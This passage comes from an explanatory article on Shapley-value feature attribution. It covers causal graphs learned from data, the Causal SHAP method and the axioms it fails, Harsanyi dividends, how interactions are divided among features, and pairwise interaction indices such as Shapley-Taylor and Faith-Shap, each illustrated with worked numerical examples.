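These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. The set of all such graphs is a Markov equivalence class. An essential graph summarises the class, with an arrow for each edge that has the same direction in every member and a plain line for each edge whose direction varies. The class can be very large. If every pair of variables is connected, each ordering of the variables gives a different graph in the class, so ten variables allow 10!, or about 3.6 million, graphs.

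Even the class may be wrong. Assaad (2025) warns in *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery and Identification of Controlled Direct Effects* that learning an essential graph relies on "strong, untestable assumptions". One of these is that effects don't cancel. If education raised savings directly but lowered them by the same amount through student loans, the two would be uncorrelated, and the PC algorithm would remove the line between them. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence* (2025) therefore studies which effects one can still identify when several classes remain possible.

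Stronger assumptions can narrow the choice to a single graph. Bucur describes a study of tunnel-boring machines by Wang, Zhang and Fu, who used DirectLiNGAM to find a complete graph for causal Shapley values. This algorithm assumes linear equations with non-normal noise, one of the conditions under which the data determine an arrow's direction.

### One list of values per graph

Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*, learn the equivalence class from data, calculate the causal Shapley values for its members, and report all of them so that the uncertainty remains visible.

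For two correlated features without a hidden common cause, the list has two entries. In Model B (f = x1·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3), they are (1.5, 1) if X1 causes X2 and (−1, 3.5) if X2 causes X1. The entries differ in sign for x1, so the data don't settle whether x1 raised or lowered the prediction. Averaging the entries to get (0.25, 2.25) would hide this, and the result is wrong for both graphs.

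Calculating every entry separately would be slow for a large class, but different graphs often give the same effect for an intervention. In the example with education, income and debts, education has causes but no effects in the second and third graphs. Setting education therefore doesn't change the joint distribution of income and debts, so v(education) is the same in both graphs. Roos and colleagues propose two methods that use such overlaps.

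On synthetic and real data, they found that their explanations were more consistent with the true causal effects than Shapley values that ignore causal relations. Even when the algorithm learned the wrong class, their explanations were closer on average to the true causal values than marginal or conditional Shapley values in most settings.

This advantage presumably comes from the arrows that the data settle, because it disappears in the two-feature case, where the data leave the direction open. If X1 causes X2 in Model B, the true share of x1 is 1.5. The list's two entries miss it by 0 and 2.5, or 1.25 on average. The marginal share, 1.25, misses by 0.25, and the conditional share, −0.75, misses by 2.25. If X2 causes X1, the marginal and conditional errors swap. If both directions are equally likely, all three approaches have an average error of 1.25. The list is still more transparent,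 because it shows the reader that the direction matters.

### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, also learn the graph from data, but they return a single set of values. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm looks for a graph of the features and the target.
2. An algorithm called IDA estimates the strength of each arrow by regression and averages it over the graphs in the equivalence class. The causal strength Wᵢ of feature i is the sum, over all paths from i to the target, of the product of the strengths along the path.
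3. The method calculates causal Shapley values φᵢ for the model, using linear regressions with normal noise to simulate the missing features. It multiplies each φᵢ by the weight γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σⱼ |Wⱼ|.
4. It rescales the results so that they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

Ng and colleagues report that, on synthetic and real datasets, the method lowers the attributions of features that are merely correlated with the target. But the weights ensure this whatever the model does, since a feature with no path to the target has a weight of zero. This can mislead someone who wants to know about the model, though it may suit someone who wants to know about the target. If a model relies heavily on bug reports to predict renewals, Causal SHAP gives bug reports zero and divides their share among the other features. If a model diagnoses flu from temperature alone, the weight of its only input would be 0/0, because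 temperature doesn't cause flu.

Multiplying by causal strength also counts causal effects twice. In Model A (f = 2·x2), suppose the target equals 2·X2 plus noise and the graph is X1 → X2 → target. The causal Shapley values, (0.5, 5.5), already reflect how strongly X1 affects X2. The causal strengths are W₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and W₂ = 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and Causal SHAP gives (0.26, 5.74).

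These numbers also depend on the units. If X2 is an amount in dollars and we convert it to cents, its strength per unit falls from 2 to 0.02, while W₁ is still 1. Causal SHAP now gives (4.92, 1.08) for the same person and prediction. Standardising the features first would avoid this, but ordinary Shapley values don't need that precaution.

### Which axioms survive the reweighting?

Ng and colleagues state that their method preserves three properties of SHAP: the values add up to the right total, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. They prove the third property, consistency, for the values before rescaling. A small example shows that it can fail after rescaling, although they write that it is "easy to see" that it still holds.

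Let X1 and X2 be independent with mean 0, and let x1 = x2 = 1. Suppose X1 affects the target three times as strongly as X2, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The weights depend on the target, not the model, so they are the same for all three models in the table.

| Model | Causal Shapley values | Causal SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| f = x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| f = x1 + x2 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |

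Feature 1 adds 1 to every coalition in both the first and the last model. Consistency, applied in both directions, therefore requires its value to be the same in both, but the value rises from 1 to 1.5. Linearity also fails, because the values for the first two models don't add up to the values for their sum. Symmetry fails because the features are interchangeable in the last model but get different shares.

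The reweighting preserves the null-player property because a feature that never changes v already has a Shapley value of zero. Efficiency holds only because the method then rescales the results, which can cause further problems when some values are negative. In Model B with X2 → X1, for example, the causal Shapley values are −1 and 3.5. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the products are −0.8 and 0.7, which add up to −0.1. To reach the required total of 2.5, the method multiplies both products by −25, which flips their signs and gives final values of 20 and −17.5.

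Giving up an axiom can be reasonable, and asymmetric Shapley values give up symmetry for a stated reason. But Causal SHAP also loses linearity and consistency, and its weights don't correspond to any question about the model or the target. Listing the causal Shapley values for each plausible graph uses the same discovered structure and avoids these problems.

### What should an analyst disclose?

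A list that covers a whole equivalence class can still understate the uncertainty, because the PC algorithm assumes no hidden common causes. Suppose that in Model A, raising X1 by one unit raises X2 by a units, and a hidden variable accounts for the rest of their covariance of 0.5. Then v(1) = 2a, and the causal Shapley value of x1 is a. With a suitable hidden variable, any value of a fits the same data, including negative ones, whereas the equivalence class allows only a = 0.5 and a = 0.

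Anyone who publishes causal Shapley values should therefore state the causal order and where it came from. In the bank's case, the analyst might write that education comes before income and debts because most applicants finished their education first. A reader could then object that some applicants went back to university after saving enough money.

The assumptions about hidden causes need the same treatment, including the easily overlooked assumption that no hidden cause, such as parents' wealth, links different groups. For do-Shapley values, the list of assumptions must also cover hidden causes of the outcome, and the report should say which single-feature effects passed the identifiability check.

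Finally, readers need to see how much the values change across the plausible graphs. Experts or an algorithm can propose these graphs. In Model B, the share of x1 changes sign when the arrow between the features reverses, while the share of x2 stays positive. An analyst who can't rule out either direction could report that x2 raised the prediction but should not say the same of x1. For asymmetric values, the comparison should include graphs with and without each doubtful arrow, since adding even a very weak arrow can change these values abruptly.

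## Why is an interaction hard to divide even when the graph is right?

Suppose an analyst knows the true causal graph of Model B (f = x1·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3) and every equation in it. The analyst can then calculate the expected output after setting either feature or both. Setting x1 alone leaves it at its average of 0.5, setting x2 alone lowers it to 0, and setting both raises it to 3. But these results don't determine how much of the 2.5 increase over the average belongs to each feature.

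The economist John Harsanyi introduced a way to isolate the disputed part in 1959, as Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, recounts. The dividend m(T) of a coalition T is what remains of v(T) after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets, starting from m(∅) = v(∅). For two features,

m(1) = v(1) − v(∅)

m(2) = v(2) − v(∅)

m(12) = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

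The value of any coalition is then the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, including the coalition itself. In the earlier game, where two players make 2 and 4 alone and 10 together, the dividends are 2 and 4 for the single players and 4 for the pair.

Now add the features one at a time. The dividend m(T) enters the total at the moment when the last member of T arrives, so that member gets the credit for it. If every order is equally likely, each member of T comes last in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders. The Shapley value therefore divides every dividend equally:

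φᵢ = Σ over all T that contain i of m(T)/|T|.

In a single fixed order, the member of T that comes last gets all of m(T). If the orders have unequal weights, as in asymmetric Shapley values, a member's share of m(T) is the total weight of the orders in which it comes last among T.

In the glove game, the left glove has a dividend of 1 with each right glove. All three gloves together have a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the second right glove adds nothing. The formula gives the left-glove owner 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each right-glove owner 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

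One can also ignore orders and split each dividend among its features, using any shares that are not negative and add up to 1. Dehez calls the resulting allocations the Harsanyi set, and it includes every rule based on orders. Rules based on orders are more constrained. If such a rule gives x1 30% of m(12), it can't give x1 more than 30% of m(123), because whenever x1 comes last of the three features, it also comes after x2.

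A correct causal graph and the right distributions determine the causal value function, and with it every dividend. The shares are a separate choice.

### One product, three interactions

The table gives the dividends for Model B, where the features interact non-additively in the model f itself.

| Value function and orders | m(1) | m(2) | m(12) | Shares of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all orders | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | (1.25, 1.25) |
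| Conditional, all orders | 0 | 4 | −1.5 | (−0.75, 3.25) |
| Causal, all orders | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | (1.5, 1) |
| Causal, x1 first | 0 | −0.5 | 3 | (0, 2.5) |

The last two rows are based on the same effects for every intervention. They differ only in whether x1 gets half of the interaction of 3 or none of it, so no experiment could show which is right. The values v(1) and v(2) already account for the arrow X1 → X2. One could also use the arrow to choose an order, but crediting x1 first gives the whole interaction to x2, even though f treats the two features alike.

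Even the sign of the interaction in v depends on the value function. It is positive under marginal averaging and under the causal value function, where the features seem to reinforce each other. It is negative under conditioning, where they seem to counteract each other because, as before, learning x1 lowers the expected output once x2 is known.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, give a formula for the conditional values of x1 + x2 + x1·x2 when both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The part that comes from the product is

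φ₁ = x1·x2/2 + (ρ/2)·(x1² − x2² − 1),

and the same with the features swapped for φ₂. With ρ = 0.5, this reproduces the −0.75 and 3.25 in the table. The corresponding dividend is x1·x2 − ρ·(x1² + x2² − 1), or 3 − 9ρ for this case. It is positive if the correlation is below 1/3 and negative if it is above, although neither the model nor the case has changed.

### An interaction in v without one in f

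Model A (f = 2·x2) contains no interaction at all. Its causal value function does. With X1 → X2, v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 1 and v(2) = v(12) = 6, so

m(12) = 6 − 1 − 6 + 0 = −1.

Setting x1 raises the expected output by 1, but only by changing X2. Setting x2 as well removes this effect, so the dividend is −1. Dependence between the features is enough to create an interaction in v.

The dispute over orders can also be understood as a dispute over how to divide the −1, since all three methods start from the same dividends. Root-cause weighting assigns the −1 to x2, which produces (1, 5). Immediate-cause weighting assigns it to x1, which produces (0, 6), and the symmetric values assign half to each.

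Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that the dividends split the model into functions that add up to f, one for each coalition. For the causal version of Model A, the result is odd:

2·x2 = x1 + 2·x2 − x1.

The first term is the dividend of x1, the second is the dividend of x2, and the last is their supposed interaction, which contains only x1. The symmetric formula still assigns half of it to x2.

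Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that "interventional" Shapley values recover the separate terms of any additive model even when the features are dependent, whereas conditional values generally do so only if they are independent. They write the interventional version with a do-operator, but the theorem is about marginal values. Model A is a counterexample to the same claim for values that use a causal graph.

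Interaction in the model and dependence between the features can also cancel out in the dividend. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) compares two outcomes, using the share of variance explained as the value function. In the first, Y = X1 + X2 and the features are independent. In the second, Y = X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so the dividend is zero. In the second case, this is because the gain from the product exactly cancels the overlap between the features. We therefore can't tell whether a model is additive from the dividend alone, whether it is zero, as here, or −1, as in Model A.

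König and colleagues respond by fitting the best additive approximation to a function and defining the "pure interaction" as the remainder. For Model B, the best approximation is 0.5 + 0.4·(x1² − 1) + 0.4·(x2² − 1), which equals 3.7 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. The product is 3, so the pure interaction is 3 − 3.7 = −0.7, a fourth answer for the same product.

### Does the larger factor deserve more?

Kumar and colleagues argue that these difficulties arise even when features are independent. Suppose the model multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of 0. To find v(S), we multiply the known values by the averages of the missing features. The result is 0 whenever any feature is missing, so only the full set has a nonzero dividend, which equals f(x). Every feature gets f(x)/d, whatever its value.

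If X1 and X2 were independent in Model B, each would get 1.5, and each would still get 1.5 if x1 were 0.1 and x2 were 30. Marginal and conditional values agree here, and so do causal ones if the graph has no arrows between the features, so a better value function can't help.

Kumar and colleagues compare the way Shapley values divide a product with a deliberately crude rule that gives nothing to features that never matter and divides the total equally among the rest. In a linear model where one feature contributes 1 and another contributes 9, the crude rule would give each feature 5, which is uninformative. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative when a model multiplies its features.

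A natural reply is that the two factors in the product, 0.1 and 30, are equally necessary, because the output drops to 0 if either x1 or x2 returns to its average of 0. Their difference in size may also come only from the choice of units, since 0.1 metres is 10 centimetres.

This is a good answer to the question of what would happen if a feature went back to its average, but it doesn't lead directly to equal halves. If removing either factor eliminates the whole output, then credit based on necessity alone would give each factor all of f(x). The halves come from also requiring the shares to sum to the total.

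The shares also depend on how we split the product into inputs. Suppose a model multiplies a box's height by its base area, and we explain the volume relative to a baseline of zero for every input. Height gets half the credit. If the model uses length and width instead of base area, height gets a third, although it is just as necessary as before.

Changing units doesn't answer the objection about size either, because features can be compared in standard deviations. In the independent version of Model B, x1 is one standard deviation above its mean and x2 is three. About a third of cases are at least as unusual as x1 in either direction, but only about one in 370 is as unusual as x2. Someone who asks why this output is so high therefore has a reason to point to x2, and equal shares hide that reason.

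Kumar and colleagues take another example about necessity from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Some beetles grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. Lipton argued that the temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, because only the temperature is necessary. Kumar and colleagues think his argument conflicts with dividing the credit at all.

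For a beetle with both mutations, however, this is the glove game again, with the temperature as the left glove. The temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the Shapley value does favour the necessary cause. The objection is stronger for a beetle with only one mutation, because the Shapley value then gives that mutation and the temperature 1/2 each, whereas Lipton would still prefer the temperature.

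### The scale of the output

The division also depends on how we measure the output. Suppose x1 rises from 1 to 2 and x2 from 1 to 8, again with f = x1·x2. The output rises from 1 to 16, an increase of 15. Changing x1 alone adds 1 and changing x2 alone adds 7, which leaves a dividend of 7. Splitting the dividend equally gives 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 to x1 and 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 to x2, or 30% and 70% of the increase.

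If we explain the logarithm of the output instead, the product becomes a sum. In base 2, the logarithm rises from 0 to 4, and x1 adds 1 and x2 adds 3 in either order. The dividend is zero, so the shares are 25% for x1 and 75% for x2.

| Method | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 changes first | 7% | 93% |
| x2 changes first | 53% | 47% |
| Dividend split equally | 30% | 70% |
| Dividend split in proportion to the separate effects | 12.5% | 87.5% |
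| Logarithm of the output, any order | 25% | 75% |

Taking logarithms makes the disagreement disappear, but it also changes the question. We learn that x1 accounts for one of the four doublings of the output, but not how many of the 15 extra units are due to x1. If the output is a bank's loss in dollars, the bank may well want the answer in dollars. Logarithms can't be used in Model B, because its output can be negative.

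The same choice arises for classifiers, which often add up effects on the log-odds and then convert the result to a probability. Suppose the log-odds equal x1 + x2, and x1 rises from 0 to 1 while x2 rises from 0 to 3. On the log-odds scale, f has no interaction. Together the two changes raise the probability from 50% to 98%, but x1 alone would raise it to 73% and x2 alone to 95%. The dividend is about −20 percentage points because a probability can't exceed 100%.

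With two features and a single starting case, changing the scale can't reverse their ranking, because the feature with the larger effect on its own always gets more credit. With three features, the ranking of any two also depends on their effects after the third has changed, and a new scale can reverse the ranking by giving those effects more or less weight.

The division also depends on the starting case. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product x1·x2 at (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 if the starting case is (0, 0), but x2 gets the full 1 if it is (1, 0), because x1 hasn't changed. They call this disagreement without error, since each calculation is correct for its own starting case.

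### Dividing the interaction along a path

Instead of splitting the interaction equally, we can divide it according to how it builds up as the features change. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) divide each feature's change into small steps, treat every step as a player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. With one step per feature, this is the ordinary equal split.

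For example, suppose f = x1·x2² and both features rise from 0 to 1. The total change of 1 is all interaction, so the ordinary Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. If each feature moves in two steps of 0.5, there are six ways to interleave the steps. Each step of x1 adds 0.5 times the current value of x2², so x1's totals for the six sequences are 0, 0.125, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 1, which average 5/12, or about 0.42. As the steps get smaller, the shares of x1 and x2 approach 1/3 and 2/3, the same shares they get when both features move together along a straight line.

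Belahcen and Mussard object that equal division ignores whether a feature makes an interaction possible or only benefits from it later. In their example, a rejected loan applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. They argue that the account should get more than half of the credit for the interaction if the two changes help each other only once the account is open. Their method reassigned 7.4% of the total improvement in this case. It changed the ranking of the features for 12.3% of applicants in a German credit dataset. In heart disease data, it changed cholesterol's contribution from positive to negative in a case where cholesterol suppresses the effect of other features.

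The last change corrects what they call a sign error, but it is an error only if the path is the right standard. The path depends on how we code the inputs. If the model receives z = x2² instead of x2, then f = x1·z and each feature gets 1/2 again. The ordinary Shapley value doesn't change under such recoding.

The shares of the product's rise from 1 to 16 also depend on the path. A straight path gives 4.5 and 10.5, as equal division does. If both features instead grow at constant percentage rates, the shares are 3.75 and 11.25, or 25% and 75%, even though the output is still in its original units. A path is easiest to defend when it follows what actually happened, for example when a bank knows how an applicant's circumstances changed from month to month. Most predictions have no such history, because they are compared with an average rather than with the applicant's own past.

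Categorical features, such as whether an applicant has a checking account, have no intermediate values and so no path. Belahcen and Mussard construct one by mixing the model's outputs at the two endpoints. If both features in a pair are categorical, this mixing makes the interaction grow in proportion to each, so the two features again get equal shares of it.

### Bricks and mortar

Geneticists argued about this problem long before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argues that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is impossible in principle to say how much each contributed. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But when one person prepares the mortar and only the other does the bricklaying,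 comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin considers it just as absurd to split a person's height into inches from genes and inches from the environment.

The Shapley formula would credit each builder with half the wall, because neither can build any of it alone. Lewontin's argument implies that this half doesn't measure anything the builder did.

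The usual way around the problem is the analysis of variance, which splits an individual's difference from the population average into a deviation for the genotype, a deviation for the environment, an interaction between the two and an error term. If we treat genotype and environment as the players and average the outcome given each, the first three terms are the dividends m(1), m(2) and m(12). The Shapley value divides the interaction, which the analysis of variance leaves as a separate term.

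Lewontin objects even to the separate deviations, because they depend on the population. Suppose one genotype does better at low temperatures and another at high temperatures. If nearly the whole population lives in the cold, the first genotype appears superior and the interaction appears small. Over the whole range of temperatures, neither genotype is better on average and the interaction is large.

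The same is true of Model B. With independent features that both average 0, the case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 gets shares of (1.5, 1.5). If the average of X1 is 1 instead, the shares become (0, 3) because x1 now equals its average, even though the function and the case are the same. This is fine if the question is why the output differs from what is normal in this population, but it is a serious problem if someone reads the shares as a permanent fact about how the features work.

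Lewontin makes an exception for causes whose effects add up. For causal Shapley values, an additive f is not enough for this exception to apply. In Model A, the formula of f is additive, but the effects of setting the features are not, because one feature affects the other.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which cause made more difference. The effects of forces acting on a particle add up, so one can say how much each force contributed. When causes interact, the first question may have no answer, but one can still ask what difference each cause made.

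In Model B, we can use the causal graph to work out how much difference each feature makes. With x2 set to 3, setting x1 to 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 3. With x1 set to 1, setting x2 to 3 raises it from 0.5 to 3. The differences, 3 and 2.5, are facts about interventions, but they add up to 5.5, more than twice the total of 2.5. To turn them into shares, we need a rule that isn't in the graph.

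*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) notes wide agreement that crediting genes over environment, or the reverse, makes no sense for a single individual, although one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. But the interaction is still present at the population level. In the earlier calculation of intrinsic causal contributions for Model B, the product of X1 and the noise in X2 accounted for 0.75 of the output's total variance of 1.25, and the formula divided that part equally too.

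### Why additivity matters

Defenders of equal division can point out that it follows from the axioms. Consider a game in which a coalition is worth m if it contains every player in a set T, and nothing otherwise. The null-player property gives zero to everyone outside T. Symmetry gives the members of T equal shares, and efficiency makes each share m/|T|. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each dividend. As *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) notes, additivity then implies that the Shapley value shares each dividend equally among the members of its coalition.

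Without additivity, the other axioms allow many more ways to divide the total. In the game where the players make 2 and 4 alone and 10 together, the Shapley value gives (4, 6). Dividing the total equally gives (5, 5), and dividing it in proportion to what the players make alone gives (3.33, 6.67). All three allocations are compatible with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property.

Kumar and colleagues consider additivity the weak point because the sum of two games has little meaning. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". This worry is reasonable for business partners, because two ventures may affect each other, and what a partner can demand in one may depend on the other.

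Sums are more natural for models. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and Heskes and colleagues point out that, by linearity, the forest's attributions are the same average of the trees' attributions. This is a good reason to want additivity. But the proof also applies additivity to dividends such as the −1 in Model A, which no part of the program computes.

Equal division requires symmetry as well as additivity. Attribution that adds features in a fixed order is additive, but it gives each dividend to a single feature. Symmetry therefore needs its own defense, which is weakest when the features play different causal roles.

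Il Idrissi and colleagues regard only efficiency as essential and would choose the sharing rule to suit the purpose. Their example is a model f = X1 + X2 with an unused feature X3 that has a correlation of ρ with X1. All three features have a variance of 1, and X2 is independent of the other two. The Shapley formula gives X3 a share of ρ²/4 of the explained variance. With ρ = 0.8, the shares of X1, X2 and X3 are 34%, 50% and 16%. A rule called proportional marginal effects gives 50%, 50% and 0% instead, because it starts from how much explained variance is lost when a feature is removed from the full set, and removing X3 loses none.

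This is useful for finding inputs that the model doesn't need. But if X3 causes X1, the zero hides X3's influence on the output. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that a sharing rule can't correct a badly chosen value function. Splitting an interaction in proportion to the features' separate effects also fails when those effects are all zero, as in Kumar and colleagues' product of independent features, because it would mean dividing 0 by 0.

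### Fairness or summary?

One defense of the equal split treats it as a convention about fairness. In a partnership, any member of T can withhold the dividend by staying away, so all members have the same bargaining power over it, and equal division is a sensible agreement. Dehez describes the Shapley value as "more of a normative tool" than an estimate of what a player can expect. If the game doesn't capture some reason to treat partners differently, game theorists can give the players weights and divide each dividend according to those weights.

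The people who receive explanations have an interest in consistency, even though the features themselves don't bargain and aren't owed fair treatment. If a bank announced in advance that it would divide every interaction equally, it couldn't adjust the rule to make a sensitive feature look unimportant in a particular case. That is an advantage in an audit, but a different rule announced in advance would protect people from the same abuse, so the advantage supports having a fixed rule rather than equal division in particular.

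The other defence treats the Shapley value as an additive summary rather than a fair division. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe any allocation as a way to compress 2ᵈ coalition values into d numbers, and the Shapley value does this well in the least-squares sense described earlier. On this view, it doesn't matter that an interaction has no true division, because the shares are only meant to approximate the coalition values.

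This seems the better defence, because one can check how good the summary is. With two features, each share differs from the effect of that feature alone by half the dividend. In the causal version of Model B, where the dividend is 3, x1 gets 1.5 although setting it alone has no effect on the expected output, and x2 gets 1 although setting it alone lowers the expected output by 0.5. Both shares are off by 1.5. In Model A, where the dividend is −1, they are off by only 0.5. The summary becomes more misleading as the interactions in v grow relative to the separate effects.

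A reader can't tell from the shares which situation applies. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that different functions can have the same Shapley values, and that a feature can get zero even though it takes part in several interactions. For example, suppose f = x1·x2 + x1·x3, with independent features that average 0. If x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and x3 = −2, the products are 2 and −2. x1 gets half of each, so its total is zero.

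Even with a causal graph, one can't assess synergy or redundancy from the values of individual features, as Witter and colleagues note for do-Shapley values. For Model B, a reader who sees only the causal values of 1.5 and 1 can't tell that neither feature raises the expected output on its own.

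## Do separate interaction scores solve the problem?

One remedy is to report the interaction as a separate score instead of dividing it between the features. For the causal version of Model B (f = x1·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3), the scores are then 0 for x1, −0.5 for x2 and 3 for the pair. They still add up to 2.5, and they show that neither feature raises the expected output on its own.

Separate interaction scores can correct a misleading impression. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains a model's predicted price for a property in San Francisco. Ordinary Shapley values suggest that the property's longitude and latitude each raise the price. When pairs of features get their own scores, latitude no longer has a positive score, and the increase is attributed to the combination, because only the two coordinates together place the property in San Francisco.

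With two features, there is only one interaction, so giving it its own score leaves nothing to divide. But 20 features have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. Nobody can read a million scores, so most methods only score groups up to a maximum size, often two. They then have to divide the larger interactions among the groups they do score.

### A product of three features

Suppose a model multiplies three binary features that all equal 1, and we replace absent features with 0. Then v(123) = 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. The only nonzero dividend is the 1 that belongs to all three features together, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. Now suppose we can report scores for single features and pairs, but not for the triple.

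The oldest method is the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999. For features i and j and a coalition T of other features, let

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is what i and j add together beyond what each adds separately. The index averages it over all T:

I(ij) = Σ over T of [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T).

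In the example, Δ is 0 without the third feature and 1 with it. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so each pair scores 1/2. Single features keep their Shapley values of 1/3. The scores add up to 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5, which is more than the total of 1 to be explained.

The index satisfies a recursive rule instead of efficiency. Under this rule, a pair's score must equal the Shapley value that i and j would get as one merged player, minus the values that each would get if the other were absent. Three later methods restore efficiency but do not satisfy this rule.

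Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, score a single feature by what it adds on its own, v(i) − v(∅). For a pair, they add the features in a random order, compute Δᵢⱼ for the coalition of features added before both i and j, and average over all orders. This divides the dividend of any larger set of features equally among the pairs in that set. Here each pair gets 1/3 and each single feature gets 0.

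The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg start from the Shapley interaction index and correct the smaller groups for double counting. If n = 2, pairs keep their scores and a single feature gets

φᵢ − ½ · Σ over j of I(ij) = 1/3 − ½ · (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends the least-squares view of the Shapley value. It fits scores for features and pairs so that the scores inside each coalition add up as closely as possible to the coalition's value under v. The fit uses the same weights as Kernel SHAP and must be exact for the empty set and the full set. In this example it also gives −1/6 and 1/2.

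| Method | Single feature | Pair | Efficient | Recursive rule | Larger interactions stay out of single scores | Best weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | no | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | yes | no | no | yes |

All four methods satisfy linearity, symmetry and a version of the null-player property, so those axioms can't settle which scores are right.

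Faith-Shap's score of −1/6 for each single feature is hard to interpret, because adding a feature never lowers the output in this example. The negative score only offsets the pairs' scores, which are too high. Faith-Shap is still the better approximation. Its scores miss the value of each single feature and each pair by 1/6, while Shapley-Taylor's are exact for single features but miss every pair by 1/3, which makes the total squared error twice as large.

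n-Shapley and Faith-Shap stop agreeing once the model multiplies four features. The error in this table is the weighted squared error that Faith-Shap minimises.

| Method | Single feature | Pair | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.167 | 0.271 |
| n-Shapley | −0.25 | 0.333 | 0.146 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.138 |

If we split each pair's score equally between its two features, all three methods return the ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. The shares match the Shapley values in any game because they satisfy Shapley's four axioms. The methods differ only in how they present the interactions before that split.

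Allowing scores for triples solves the problem for the product of three features, where the triple gets 1 and everything else gets 0. But a product of four features still leaves the choice of how to divide its dividend among triples. Only a list of all 2ᵈ dividends avoids this choice.

### Eleven workers who get in each other's way

The choice of method can change the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine a task for 11 workers in which one worker alone produces nothing. A larger group produces one unit per member, minus a loss of p for every pair of members. A natural summary would give each worker a score of about 1 and each pair a score of about −p.

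| Loss per pair | Shapley-Taylor (worker, pair) | n-Shapley (worker, pair) | Faith-Shap (worker, pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | (0, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.95, −0.091) |
| p = 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.1) | (0.95, −0.191) |

Faith-Shap comes closest to the natural summary. When p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives the pairs a positive score although the workers hinder each other. When p = 0.2, all 11 workers together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives every worker and every pair a score of zero.

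The example does favour a method based on fit, since a formula with only single and pair terms describes every group except a lone worker. Shapley-Taylor's zero is also correct for someone who wants to know what one worker can do alone. But pairwise scores are easy to misread as a description of how pairs behave in general, and of the three methods, that reading is roughly right here only for Faith-Shap.

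### How much do the shares leave out?

One can keep the ordinary Shapley values instead of listing interactions, and attach a warning to any values that leave out a lot of information. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose such a warning in *Shapley Residuals* (2021).

We can picture the coalitions as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ by one feature. To find the residual of feature i, we write its marginal contribution on every edge where i joins the coalition and 0 on every other edge. We then find the function vᵢ on the corners whose changes along the edges best fit these numbers by least squares. The total change in vᵢ from the empty set to the full set is the Shapley value of i. The residual is the set of mismatches left on the edges, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares.

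In the causal version of Model B, x1's marginal contribution is 0 if x2 is absent and 3 if x2 is present. The best-fitting v₁ is 0 for ∅, 0.75 for {1}, −0.75 for {2} and 1.5 for {1, 2}.

| Edge | Number to match | Change in v₁ | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ to {1} | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| ∅ to {2} | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| {1} to {1, 2} | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| {2} to {1, 2} | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

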